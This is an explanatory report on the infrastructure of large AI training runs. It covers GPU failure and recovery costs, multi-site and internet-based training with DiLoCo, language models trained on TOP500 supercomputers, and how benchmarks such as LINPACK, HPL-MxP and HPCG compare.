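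Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta's later experience was mixed. The table includes their figures. "Effective time" is the share of elapsed time that a cluster spends on useful training.

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Effective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | – | up to 97% |
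| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| Later Meta run | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, ordinary recovery | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, new recovery method | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

The run on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a lower rate per GPU than Llama 3.1's. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes for a cluster of that size, so scaling up a smaller cluster's interruption rate by the number of GPUs can be far too optimistic for a new and larger one.

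### What checkpoints and restarts cost

To limit the damage, training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimiser's records. After a failure, the program loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Frequent checkpoints take time to save, while rare ones mean more repeated work. A formula from the 1970s gives the best compromise:

interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × time between failures).

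If saving pauses training for 10 seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is just under eight minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then take up about 4% of the cluster's time. If failures come every 18 minutes, the best interval shrinks to two and a half minutes and that share rises to about 14%.

Developers can lose less training time to failures by saving checkpoints more often. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, saves one at every step and keeps backups on other machines in the cluster. Wan and colleagues report that checkpoints every 30 minutes or every 100 steps had been common, and that ByteDance's method slows training by less than 0.9%.

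Restarting is harder to speed up. Reconnecting the GPUs alone took about 200 seconds with 98,000 of them, up from 17 seconds with 16,000. A full restart at the larger scale took up to ten minutes, which leaves eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. That figure overstates progress because it includes time spent repeating steps.

*Checkmate* (2025) estimates that the work lost to failures grows with the square of the cluster's size. A cluster with twice as many GPUs has failures twice as often, and each failure stops twice as many GPUs.

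After a failure, Meta's new method stops only part of the cluster. The GPUs are split into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model, and when one group fails the others continue. The repaired group downloads the current model from a healthy one while the others work on their next step. At the end of that step, the repaired group contributes a gradient of zero, receives the others' combined gradient and makes the same update as they do. The method cut the interruption from ten minutes to three.

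Meta measured the recovery time in a single experiment with 98,000 GPUs, so the 80% figure is rough. It tested the effect on the model's quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

### Faults that don't stop the run

Sometimes a faulty chip produces a wrong number without any error message. Because the copies of the model add up their gradients, one bad value can spread to all of them. Google estimated that such errors happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). On Meta's 32,000 GPUs, these errors and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but finding each cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to more than 10 million.

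A slow chip can also hold up thousands of others, since they need its results to continue. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, midday heat slowed the GPUs enough to make training speed vary by 1–2% over the day.

### Same peak speed, different training speed

Two clusters with the same chips have the same peak speed, but one may train much faster. At 100,000 GPUs, a cluster using the better of Meta's two recovery methods would be 1.8 times as productive as one using the other. Si and colleagues report that better communication software shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12% on the same hardware. Peak speed can also rank different chips in the wrong order for training. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X was less useful for large-scale training than the H100 because of the MI300X's software, despite its higher theoretical speed.

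A LINPACK result would reflect only some of these differences, because a large matrix partly compensates for a slow network and the run is short. At Llama 3.1's failure rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have about an even chance of completing a two-hour run without an interruption, and its operators could repeat a failed run.

Pilz and colleagues have good reason to count clusters by peak speed anyway, because an owner can replace a weak network, usually for 10–20% of the cost of the whole system. For Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion, that would be $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, which is affordable for a company that has already bought the chips. Peak speed is therefore a reasonable guide to what a cluster could do after an upgrade, but a poorer guide to what it can do now. But a new network wouldn't add memory to the chips, prevent most failures or raise the critical batch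 size.

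## What counts as one machine when training spans several sites?

Each entry on the TOP500 is one computer system. Its processors have to exchange numbers throughout the LINPACK benchmark, so in practice they are all in one place. Folding@home, a network of volunteers' computers that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 exaflop/s at its peak. That was more than the TOP500 combined at the time, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But the volunteers' computers worked on separate pieces of the problem, and home internet connections would be far too slow for LINPACK.

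AI training falls between these two cases. A developer can split a run between buildings, or even between states, if the sites can exchange updates to the model fast enough, so it is unclear which chips make up the machine. Pilz and colleagues considered four ways to define an AI supercomputer: all the chips in one building, on one campus, within a fixed distance such as 2 or 5 miles, or in any group that can train a large model together. Counting by building would separate neighbouring buildings that have fast links between them, and counting by distance requires exact locations, which are mostly unknown. The last definition is closest to what matters for training, but owners almost never publish enough about the links between their sites to apply it. Pilz and colleagues chose to count by campus, and left 36 entries out of their analysis because they covered, or might have covered, more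 than one cluster.

### What companies have disclosed

Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, a collection of company statements on the subject, describes groups of 4,096 TPU v4 chips, each with a copy of the model. The groups combined their gradients at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism. Google didn't disclose how many sites it used or how far apart they were, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out. For Gemini 2.5 it split the work between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

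| Run or network | Sites | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First Gemini | Several data centres, distances undisclosed | Released model |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several nearby buildings | Released model |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Several clusters | Released model |
| Nvidia, 340 billion parameters | Two data centres 1,000 km apart | Test |
| Google, 12 billion parameters | Four US regions | Experiment |
| Microsoft Fairwater | Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart | Announced network, no released model named |

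Microsoft has made the largest claims about long-distance training. Its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that the company had finished its first Fairwater site in Wisconsin by June 2026. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each site as a single cluster whose GPUs have connections of 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The network between sites includes 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre. In 2025, Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie put its capacity at up to 400 terabits, presumably per second.

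*An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) gives a chip count that is much too precise for an estimate but probably the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI's figure for the site's speed ten months earlier implies about 200,000 GB200s. With 304,000 chips, the combined capacity of the GPU connections inside the Atlanta site would be about 600 times that of the network between sites.

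Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes Alistair Speirs, a manager, describing a network of sites that supports one job. *Infinite scale* focuses more on assigning different kinds of work to different sites. Neither announcement names a released model that Microsoft or a customer trained across both sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said at the time that nobody had really needed to train across regions yet, because nobody had reached Microsoft's scale. That is hard to reconcile with Google's account of training Gemini at several sites, unless those sites were close together.

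Companies spread training across sites mainly because they can't get enough power in one place. The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Microsoft gives land and power as its reasons for building so far from Wisconsin. The links between sites are easier to obtain. According to an analysis cited in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), large cloud companies could use the "dark fibre" (unused cable) that already runs across the United States.

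### Exchanging updates less often

Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters, and each step takes 5 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If the sites exchange them at every step, each has to send about 320 Gbit/s.

Google DeepMind researchers published a way to reduce this traffic in 2023, called DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication). All sites start with the same parameters, θ_old. Each then trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others, using an ordinary optimiser. After H steps, site m has parameters θ_m and calculates how far they have moved. The sites average these changes:

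Δ = average of (θ_old − θ_m) over all sites.

A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ_old. Every site receives the result and starts the next round from it.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 on one site and 0.94 on the other, the average decrease is 0.08. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.92, the average of the two copies. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so repeated changes in the same direction build up. In the original experiments, using momentum worked much better than plain averaging.

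With H = 100, the sites in the example exchange 200 gigabytes every 500 seconds instead of every 5, so the average traffic falls from 320 to 3.2 Gbit/s. A link of that speed is enough only if the sites can send data while they train. In the original method, training stops during the exchange, so a 3.2 Gbit/s link would leave the chips idle for 500 seconds after every 500 seconds of work. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues.

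The method reduces traffic but lets the copies of the model diverge. Each site then computes gradients for a slightly different model, so the average of the copies' changes differs from what a single large cluster would have computed.

### How much quality DiLoCo loses

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this penalty on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, tuned the settings separately for each method, and had the copies exchange changes every 30 steps. The table shows the final loss for three of the model sizes.

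| Parameters | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 copy | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.351 |

With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than that of ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. With two copies, DiLoCo was slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues predicted that it would remain better in larger models, and it did at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

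This doesn't mean that splitting training between sites improves the model. DiLoCo with one copy of the model saves no communication, but it did better than DiLoCo with two. At 2.4 billion parameters, using two copies instead of one raised the loss by about 0.3%, and using eight raised it by 1.5%. The outer optimiser's momentum helps even on a single site, so a developer with one large cluster could use DiLoCo too.

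Epoch AI equates going from one copy of the model to eight with losing a third of the training compute. If each further eightfold increase had the same proportional effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need six times the compute of a centralised one. This estimate extrapolates far beyond eight copies, but a company linking a handful of large sites wouldn't need to rely on it.

In the versions described so far, fast sites still have to wait for slow or broken ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects changes from whichever groups of chips are ready, allows the others a short grace period if there is time, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens, across eight groups of chips, averaged 69.8% on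 seven text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips.

Other results were mixed. After further training on instructions and tasks, the DiLoCo version of the 5-billion-parameter model scored about three points lower than the ordinary one on MMLU-Pro but almost twelve points higher on a set of school mathematics problems. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

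*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation would have allowed. But all of these models are small. By the 6ND rule, the trillion-token run took about 3×10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the amount estimated for Grok 4.

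### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Companies that can afford dedicated fibre may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI examined whether ordinary data parallelism, in which sites exchange gradients at every step, could support a 10-gigawatt training run, which would draw more power than any single US plant can supply. The hypothetical run uses 23 sites near gas power plants with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Together, the sites hold about 3.7 million GPUs, which would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, 100 times Grok 4's training compute.

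Epoch AI assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. It extrapolated from smaller experiments to estimate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps, each of which may last up to 4.8 seconds. The sites must exchange gradients within about a quarter of a second per step to keep the slowdown within 5%.

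Distance accounts for little of that time. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, so 4,800 km adds 24 milliseconds. Exchanging gradients is the larger problem, because the sites have to do it for all 72 trillion parameters, including the inactive ones. Doing so in about 0.2 seconds requires links of 6 petabits per second, 15 times the capacity Guthrie gave for Microsoft's whole network. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

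Current models need much less. A model with 2 trillion parameters has 4 terabytes of gradients at two bytes per parameter. If Microsoft could use all 400 terabits per second between two sites, exchanging them would take 0.08 seconds, or 0.8 seconds with a tenth of that capacity. Bandwidth therefore seems unlikely to stop Microsoft from training a model across Wisconsin and Atlanta.

Training across several sites has more serious drawbacks than the bandwidth it requires. More links mean more possible failures, and the software for saving, scheduling and synchronising the run becomes more complicated. Cables that cross state lines need permits, which take work to obtain. Separate sites may also be unable to run future training methods that need more communication, which a single campus could run. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer the largest single sites they can power and to spread training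 out only when they have no alternative, probably for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

### Training over the internet

Smaller developers have tried to pool computers over ordinary internet connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 at that speed would take 5,000 years if the computers exchanged data at every step.

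Prime Intellect tested DiLoCo at a larger scale with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s trained it on a trillion tokens. The groups took 100 training steps between exchanges and sent their weight changes in 8-bit form. Each round had about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of communication, so the chips spent roughly 16% of the time waiting for the network.

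Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Covenant-72B*, training a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs could join, and a program checked whether their updates improved the model. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. Their software divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits per block instead of 131,072 in FP32, which cut each upload 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The software saved most of what it left out and added it to the next round's changes.

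Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant scored lower, with 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models used different data, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the slow network hurt Covenant's performance. Llama 2 is also a weak baseline by now, since Meta released it in 2023. Covenant's training took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

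At the end of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that internet-based training was unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. It found that the compute used in internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but it expects a shortage of chips to end the faster growth before bandwidth does. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the useful speed of Fairwater Atlanta. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about half of what it took to train Llama 3.1 405B.

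### Why reinforcement learning needs less communication

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts at tasks need a recent copy of the model and send back text, so they don't have to exchange gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, so 10,000 attempts come to 0.4 gigabytes. A fresh copy of a 100-billion-parameter model is 200 gigabytes, but it travels in one direction and can arrive late. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generating chips often use a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

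Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes contributed, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as training on them. Reflection AI divided the chips it used for Beam between these two tasks in similar proportions, so around 80% of them could have been at other sites.

Remote generation also has drawbacks. Some attempts come from an outdated model, and the training chips have to run the text through the current model before training on it. Each remote site also needs enough memory for the whole model. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so spreading this work out isn't always the best choice, even when it's possible.

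### Rankings of single machines

A ranking of single machines can underestimate how much computing power a company can use for one model, and reinforcement learning makes the error larger. For pretraining, the largest site is a fairly good guide, because one site is enough for the runs that outsiders know about. According to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Fairwater Atlanta alone could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At Epoch AI's estimate of 3×10^20 useful FLOP/s, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about 19 days. This assumes 30% of the 8-bit peak, which is optimistic given the published results. At half that utilisation, the run would still take less than six weeks.

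Adding up all of a company's chips, by contrast, overstates the computing power it can use for one training run. Many of the chips serve customers or run experiments. The Fairwater sites, for example, support OpenAI, Microsoft's AI team and Microsoft's Copilot products. Some chips are at sites without fast links to the others. Even if a company could free and connect all of them, the critical batch size would limit how many could usefully work on one pretraining run. Meta said it had 350,000 H100s at the end of 2024, more than 20 times the number it had used to train Llama 3.1 405B earlier that year.

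## What language models have TOP500 machines trained?

Switzerland's Alps and Japan's Fugaku have almost the same LINPACK speed, at 435 and 442 petaflop/s. But the largest language model known to have been trained on Alps took about 230 times as much computation as Fugaku-LLM, the best-known model from Fugaku. Neither model took nearly as much computation as the largest training runs of its time, and none of the current top five machines on the list is publicly known to have trained a leading model.

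### Models trained to completion

Fugaku was fourth on the list when a group of Japanese universities and companies released Fugaku-LLM in May 2024. Tokyo Tech, a member of the group, says the model was trained on 380 billion tokens, about 60% of them Japanese. The model has 13 billion parameters, so the 6ND rule gives a training compute of 3.0×10^22 FLOP, slightly less than LineShine's LINPACK run.

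Fugaku-LLM's developers used 13,824 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) suggests that the whole machine could train a model with maybe 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Both numbers are about 11.5 times Fugaku-LLM's, so the training run would need 132 times the compute. With 11.5 times the nodes, it would take 11.5 times as long.

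The table compares Fugaku-LLM with the main finished models from Alps and Aurora. The last column uses Llama 3.1 405B as the frontier run for 2024 and Grok 4 for 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Machine and rank at the time | Chips or nodes used | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM, 13 billion parameters (2024) | Fugaku, 4th | 8.7% | 0.38 trillion | 3.0×10^22 | 0.08% |
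| Apertus, 70 billion (2025) | Alps, 8th | up to 38% | 15 trillion | 6.7×10^24 | 1.3% |
| Mula-7B-A1B, 7 billion, 1.3 billion active (2026) | Aurora, 3rd | 2.4% | 4 trillion | 3.1×10^22 | 0.006% |

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs Alps. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours. Dividing the training compute by that time gives 312 teraflop/s per GPU, or 32% of the 16-bit peak. That is respectable, though lower than Meta's 41% for Llama 3.1 405B, and it excludes failures and downtime. The developers estimate that repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, with about a third of that time lost to overheads.

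In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an update that trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens and taught it to handle images and sound. The update added about an eighth to the model's training compute. They say fully open models, which come with their data and training code, still trail models whose developers release only the weights.

The Aurora models are much smaller. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, trained on 3,072 of the machine's 127,488 GPU tiles (each GPU has two tiles, which the software treats as separate processors). The mixture-of-experts model in the table averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests. OLMoE, an open model with the same design, trained slightly longer on the same data and averaged 68.5%. The software evidently worked,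 but a run this small is a weak test of an exascale machine.

European projects have mostly used a few hundred to a couple of thousand GPUs. *FinGPT* (2023) used up to 192 of the 2,978 GPU nodes in LUMI, then third on the list, to train Finnish models. The Mecellem models used at most 400 H100s in MareNostrum 5. In France, Lucie 7B took 574,564 H100-hours on Jean Zay, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Its training data is given as 2.3 trillion tokens, which implies that the chips ran at only about 5% of their 16-bit peak. This suggests that some owners of fast machines have trouble using them well. Lucie's training compute was about 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of Llama 3.1 405B's.

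### Tests that stop after a few steps

Some headlines about trillion-parameter models on supercomputers refer to speed tests. In 2023, when Frontier was first on the list, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model on it for ten training steps (*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*). Each of Frontier's GPUs consists of two dies, which software treats as separate GPUs, and each die reached 61.2 teraflop/s, or 32% of its 16-bit peak. The ten steps covered about 33 million tokens. Training the model on 20 trillion tokens, their example, would take about 600,000 times as long on the same hardware. They say they didn't aim to finish training the model.

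Dash and colleagues then scaled the test to 3,072 dies, about 4% of Frontier's 75,264, with no loss of efficiency. But they gave every copy of the model the same amount of work, so the batch grew with the number of dies. Each copy occupied 512 dies and processed 1,600 texts of 2,048 tokens per step. Using all of Frontier this way would require a batch of about 480 million tokens, roughly 30 times the largest they knew of in an open model's training. They expected the instability of training with such large batches to be a major obstacle to using much of Frontier for one model.

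*Democratizing AI* (2025) is a better guide to what Frontier could do, because its test kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens. A model with 320 billion parameters ran on 32,768 dies, or 44% of the machine, at 22% of peak, which came to 1.38 exaflop/s. At that speed, training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 320 days, which is slow but not unreasonable.

Vooturi and colleagues also tested larger models on Aurora, with up to 220 billion parameters, and stopped training at 100 billion tokens. When they increased the number of tiles from 384 to 12,288, the speed per tile was about 90% of that in the 384-tile test. This doesn't show how close the tiles came to their peak speed. The batch size again grew with the number of tiles.

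In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) simulated training on four supercomputers, including JUPITER. They sent the messages that training would require but replaced the calculations with pauses of the right length. Most ways of dividing a model kept 80–95% of their speed per GPU as jobs grew, though some fell to about 75% on JUPITER. Plain data parallelism did much worse, sometimes dropping below 50% on only 64 GPUs. Real programs would be slower. On one LUMI node, an ordinary training program took about 2.5 times as long as the simulation.

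There seems to be no published language-model training run on El Capitan. The machine belongs to the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, which might not announce one.

LineShine's published AI work is mostly scientific, including the training of a billion-parameter model of the forces between atoms. 新智元's *全球第一超算跑满血DeepSeek！一张GPU没用，打造超智融合Token工厂* (2026) reports that 16 LineShine nodes also ran DeepSeek's existing 671-billion-parameter language model, generating text as fast as 80 "mainstream" GPUs. The article doesn't name the GPUs, but they were probably slower than H100s, because 80 H100s would have about twice the memory bandwidth of the 16 nodes. Running a finished model on 16 nodes is not evidence that the machine could train one.

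### Sharing a machine

Most public supercomputers serve many research groups, so users submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that assigns each job some nodes for a limited time. A training run that takes months therefore has to run as a chain of shorter jobs. On Alps, the training script saved a checkpoint shortly before each job's time ran out, and the next job resumed from that checkpoint.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the training run and other users' work interfered with each other. Unrelated jobs slowed the shared file system, which made training speed vary until the engineers moved the data to faster storage. Projects competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award, also needed time on the machine. Converting the training text into tokens put so much load on the storage that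 other users temporarily had less access to it.

Sharing a machine can also help a large project, because the centre can reassign nodes between groups of users. It gave Apertus extra nodes so that it could meet its release deadline.

Limited access to the machine accounts for most of the 74-fold gap in training compute between Apertus and Grok 4. Alps has 10,752 of the GPUs that Apertus used, which provide about 94 million GPU-hours a year, and Apertus's main run used 6% of those hours. Lucie's share of the yearly budget for Jean Zay's H100s was similar, at about 5%. If the Swiss team had used every GPU for a year at the same efficiency, the total would have been about 1.1×10^26 FLOP, around a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. So a factor of about 16 in the gap comes from the project's share of the machine's time, and a factor of less than 5 comes from the machine's size and speed. This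 split is rough, since efficiency would fall with more GPUs and no developer would want to spend a year on one run.

Alps has about five times Fugaku's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves a factor of about 45 of the difference between the two models' training compute unexplained. Part of that is because Apertus used a much larger share of Alps than the other model used of Fugaku, and the rest must come from longer training and better utilisation.

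### Software, staff and data

Most software for training large models is written for Nvidia chips. Frontier uses AMD chips, so Dash and colleagues had to convert Nvidia-specific code, build parts of the software in advance because automatic compilation failed, and get help from AMD with missing libraries. On Aurora, new routines for mixture-of-experts layers made training up to 1.7 times as fast. Lockwood notes that LineShine, which has no GPUs, needs an add-on to make up for features missing from the CPU version of PyTorch, the standard AI software.

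This obstacle has become smaller for AMD users. In late 2025, *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* reported training a model on 12 trillion tokens with AMD's chips and network hardware, and concluded that they were a viable alternative for large-scale training.

Although their machine used Nvidia chips, the Swiss engineers had to work around a fault in the Linux kernel that crashed nodes, a compiler bug that stopped most large jobs from starting, and file caches that filled the GPUs' memory. In reinforcement learning, two programs on the same node sometimes chose the same network port. The chance of this was about 0.6% at small scale but 78% on 256 nodes, so long runs were impractical until somebody found the cause. Coles and colleagues had support from Nvidia and from HPE, the machine's manufacturer, but the core of the project still took about eight months. A centre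 without such specialists might train much less on the same hardware.

Public projects also choose their data under stricter rules. The Apertus team used only openly available text, left out material with restrictive licences, and removed pages whose owners had since opted out of AI training. Such rules may make a model less capable for the same compute, though they don't reduce the compute a run needs. Fugaku-LLM's developers wanted a strong Japanese model whose whole training process they could inspect, and they didn't need frontier scale for that.

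Some public projects do their largest training runs elsewhere. NII's *Full-Scratch Learning of a Large Language Model with Approximately 172 billion Parameters* (2024) describes a Japanese model that the institute trained on commercial clouds from Google and Sakura Internet. Training on the first 0.4 trillion tokens took about 4×10^23 FLOP, 14 times Fugaku-LLM's total.

### Listed machines that could train large models

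A TOP500 machine can also be good at training language models. Microsoft's Eagle has nearly as many H100s as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and at Meta's speed per chip it could have trained that model in about 11 weeks. Eagle also ranks high on LINPACK, although Lockwood points out that machines like it aren't designed for that test. Microsoft doesn't appear to have named any model it trained on Eagle.

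In their list of the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025, Pilz and colleagues say that Mistral, a leading French AI company, likely trained Mistral Large on Leonardo, a public European machine in Italy. The list seems to run from largest to smallest, and Mistral Large appears above Llama 3.1 70B, which took more than 6×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Leonardo's 13,824 A100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 4.3 exaflop/s. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would occupy all of them for about six weeks, or a quarter of them for nearly six months.

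That is possible, but it would be an extraordinary allocation on a shared machine. Mistral may have done only part of the work there. If the attribution is right, a public machine with a high LINPACK rank trained one of the larger models of early 2024, and access mattered more than the type of machine.

### Public machines built for AI

Governments are now building or buying machines with AI in mind. 翁 reports that the US government's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, aims to use national laboratories' and companies' supercomputers for AI and science. In October 2025, Argonne National Laboratory, which houses Aurora, and Nvidia announced two machines, Solstice and Equinox, with a total of 110,000 Blackwell chips.

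China has a less publicised example. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 45,056 accelerators. Together they peak at 21 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about twice LineShine's peak, and at 1.5 exaflop/s in 64-bit. The machine isn't in the TOP500's top ten, though reaching even 30% of its 64-bit peak on LINPACK would put it there.

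Publicity for such machines increasingly cites their AI speeds, though not consistently. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* introduced LineShine with its AI training speed, which is lower than its later LINPACK result. Coles and colleagues give Alps's 64-bit speed even in a paper about training a language model.

Nvidia advertised 2,200 exaflop/s of "AI performance" for Solstice and Equinox together. That is 20 petaflop/s per chip, more than twice the B200's dense 4-bit peak, so the total is almost certainly a sparse 4-bit figure. If the chips have the B200's 64-bit speed, the two machines' combined 64-bit peak would be about 4 exaflop/s.

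## Which hardware measures work better than LINPACK?

Nvidia's "AI performance" figure for Solstice and Equinox is as misleading as a LINPACK score, but it overstates computing power for AI rather than understating it. Better measures exist, but they often give different results because training a model, serving its users and running a physical simulation strain different parts of a machine.

### Two companions to LINPACK

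HPL-MxP (MxP stands for "mixed precision") uses the same problem as LINPACK and still requires an answer with 64-bit accuracy. But entrants may do the factorisation in 16 bits or fewer and then correct the approximate answer by iterative refinement.

The method works even with a calculator that keeps only two digits. To solve 3x = 1, the calculator uses the rough reciprocal of 3, 0.33, as the first answer. Multiplying that by 3 gives 0.99, which is 0.01 short of 1. Multiplying the shortfall by 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033 and a new answer of 0.3333. Another round gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits although the reciprocal has only two, and only the shortfall needs careful arithmetic.

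In HPL-MxP, the low-precision matrices L and U serve the same purpose as 0.33. The program calculates the residual b − Ax in 64-bit arithmetic, uses L and U to calculate a correction from it, and repeats until the answer is accurate enough. Entrants normally use GMRES, a more robust version that combines several corrections. Each correction takes far less work than the factorisation. The score is LINPACK's operation count divided by the total time, including the corrections.

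HPCG, the other companion benchmark, also solves Ax = b, but with a sparse matrix like those in many physical simulations. Each row describes one point of a three-dimensional grid and has at most 27 non-zero entries, for the point itself and its 26 neighbours. The program repeatedly multiplies this matrix by a list of numbers. Each entry typically takes 12 bytes, eight for its value and four for its position, and the program uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is a sixth of an operation per byte, so an H100 could run this at no more than about 0.6 teraflop/s, less than 1% of its 64-bit peak.

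TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives the June results for the HPCG benchmark, and the top ten of the main list has not changed since then. The table shows these results beside the other two scores.

| Machine | LINPACK (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP ÷ LINPACK | HPCG (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 22.0 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 17.4 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 14.1 |
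| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 16.0 |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank, Japan) | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24 | 3.8 |

El Capitan ranks first on HPL-MxP, and LineShine ranks fourth. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* credits the American machines' gains to hardware that LineShine lacks. LineShine also has low-precision units, but they make it at most four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so its 3.6-fold gain is close to the limit.

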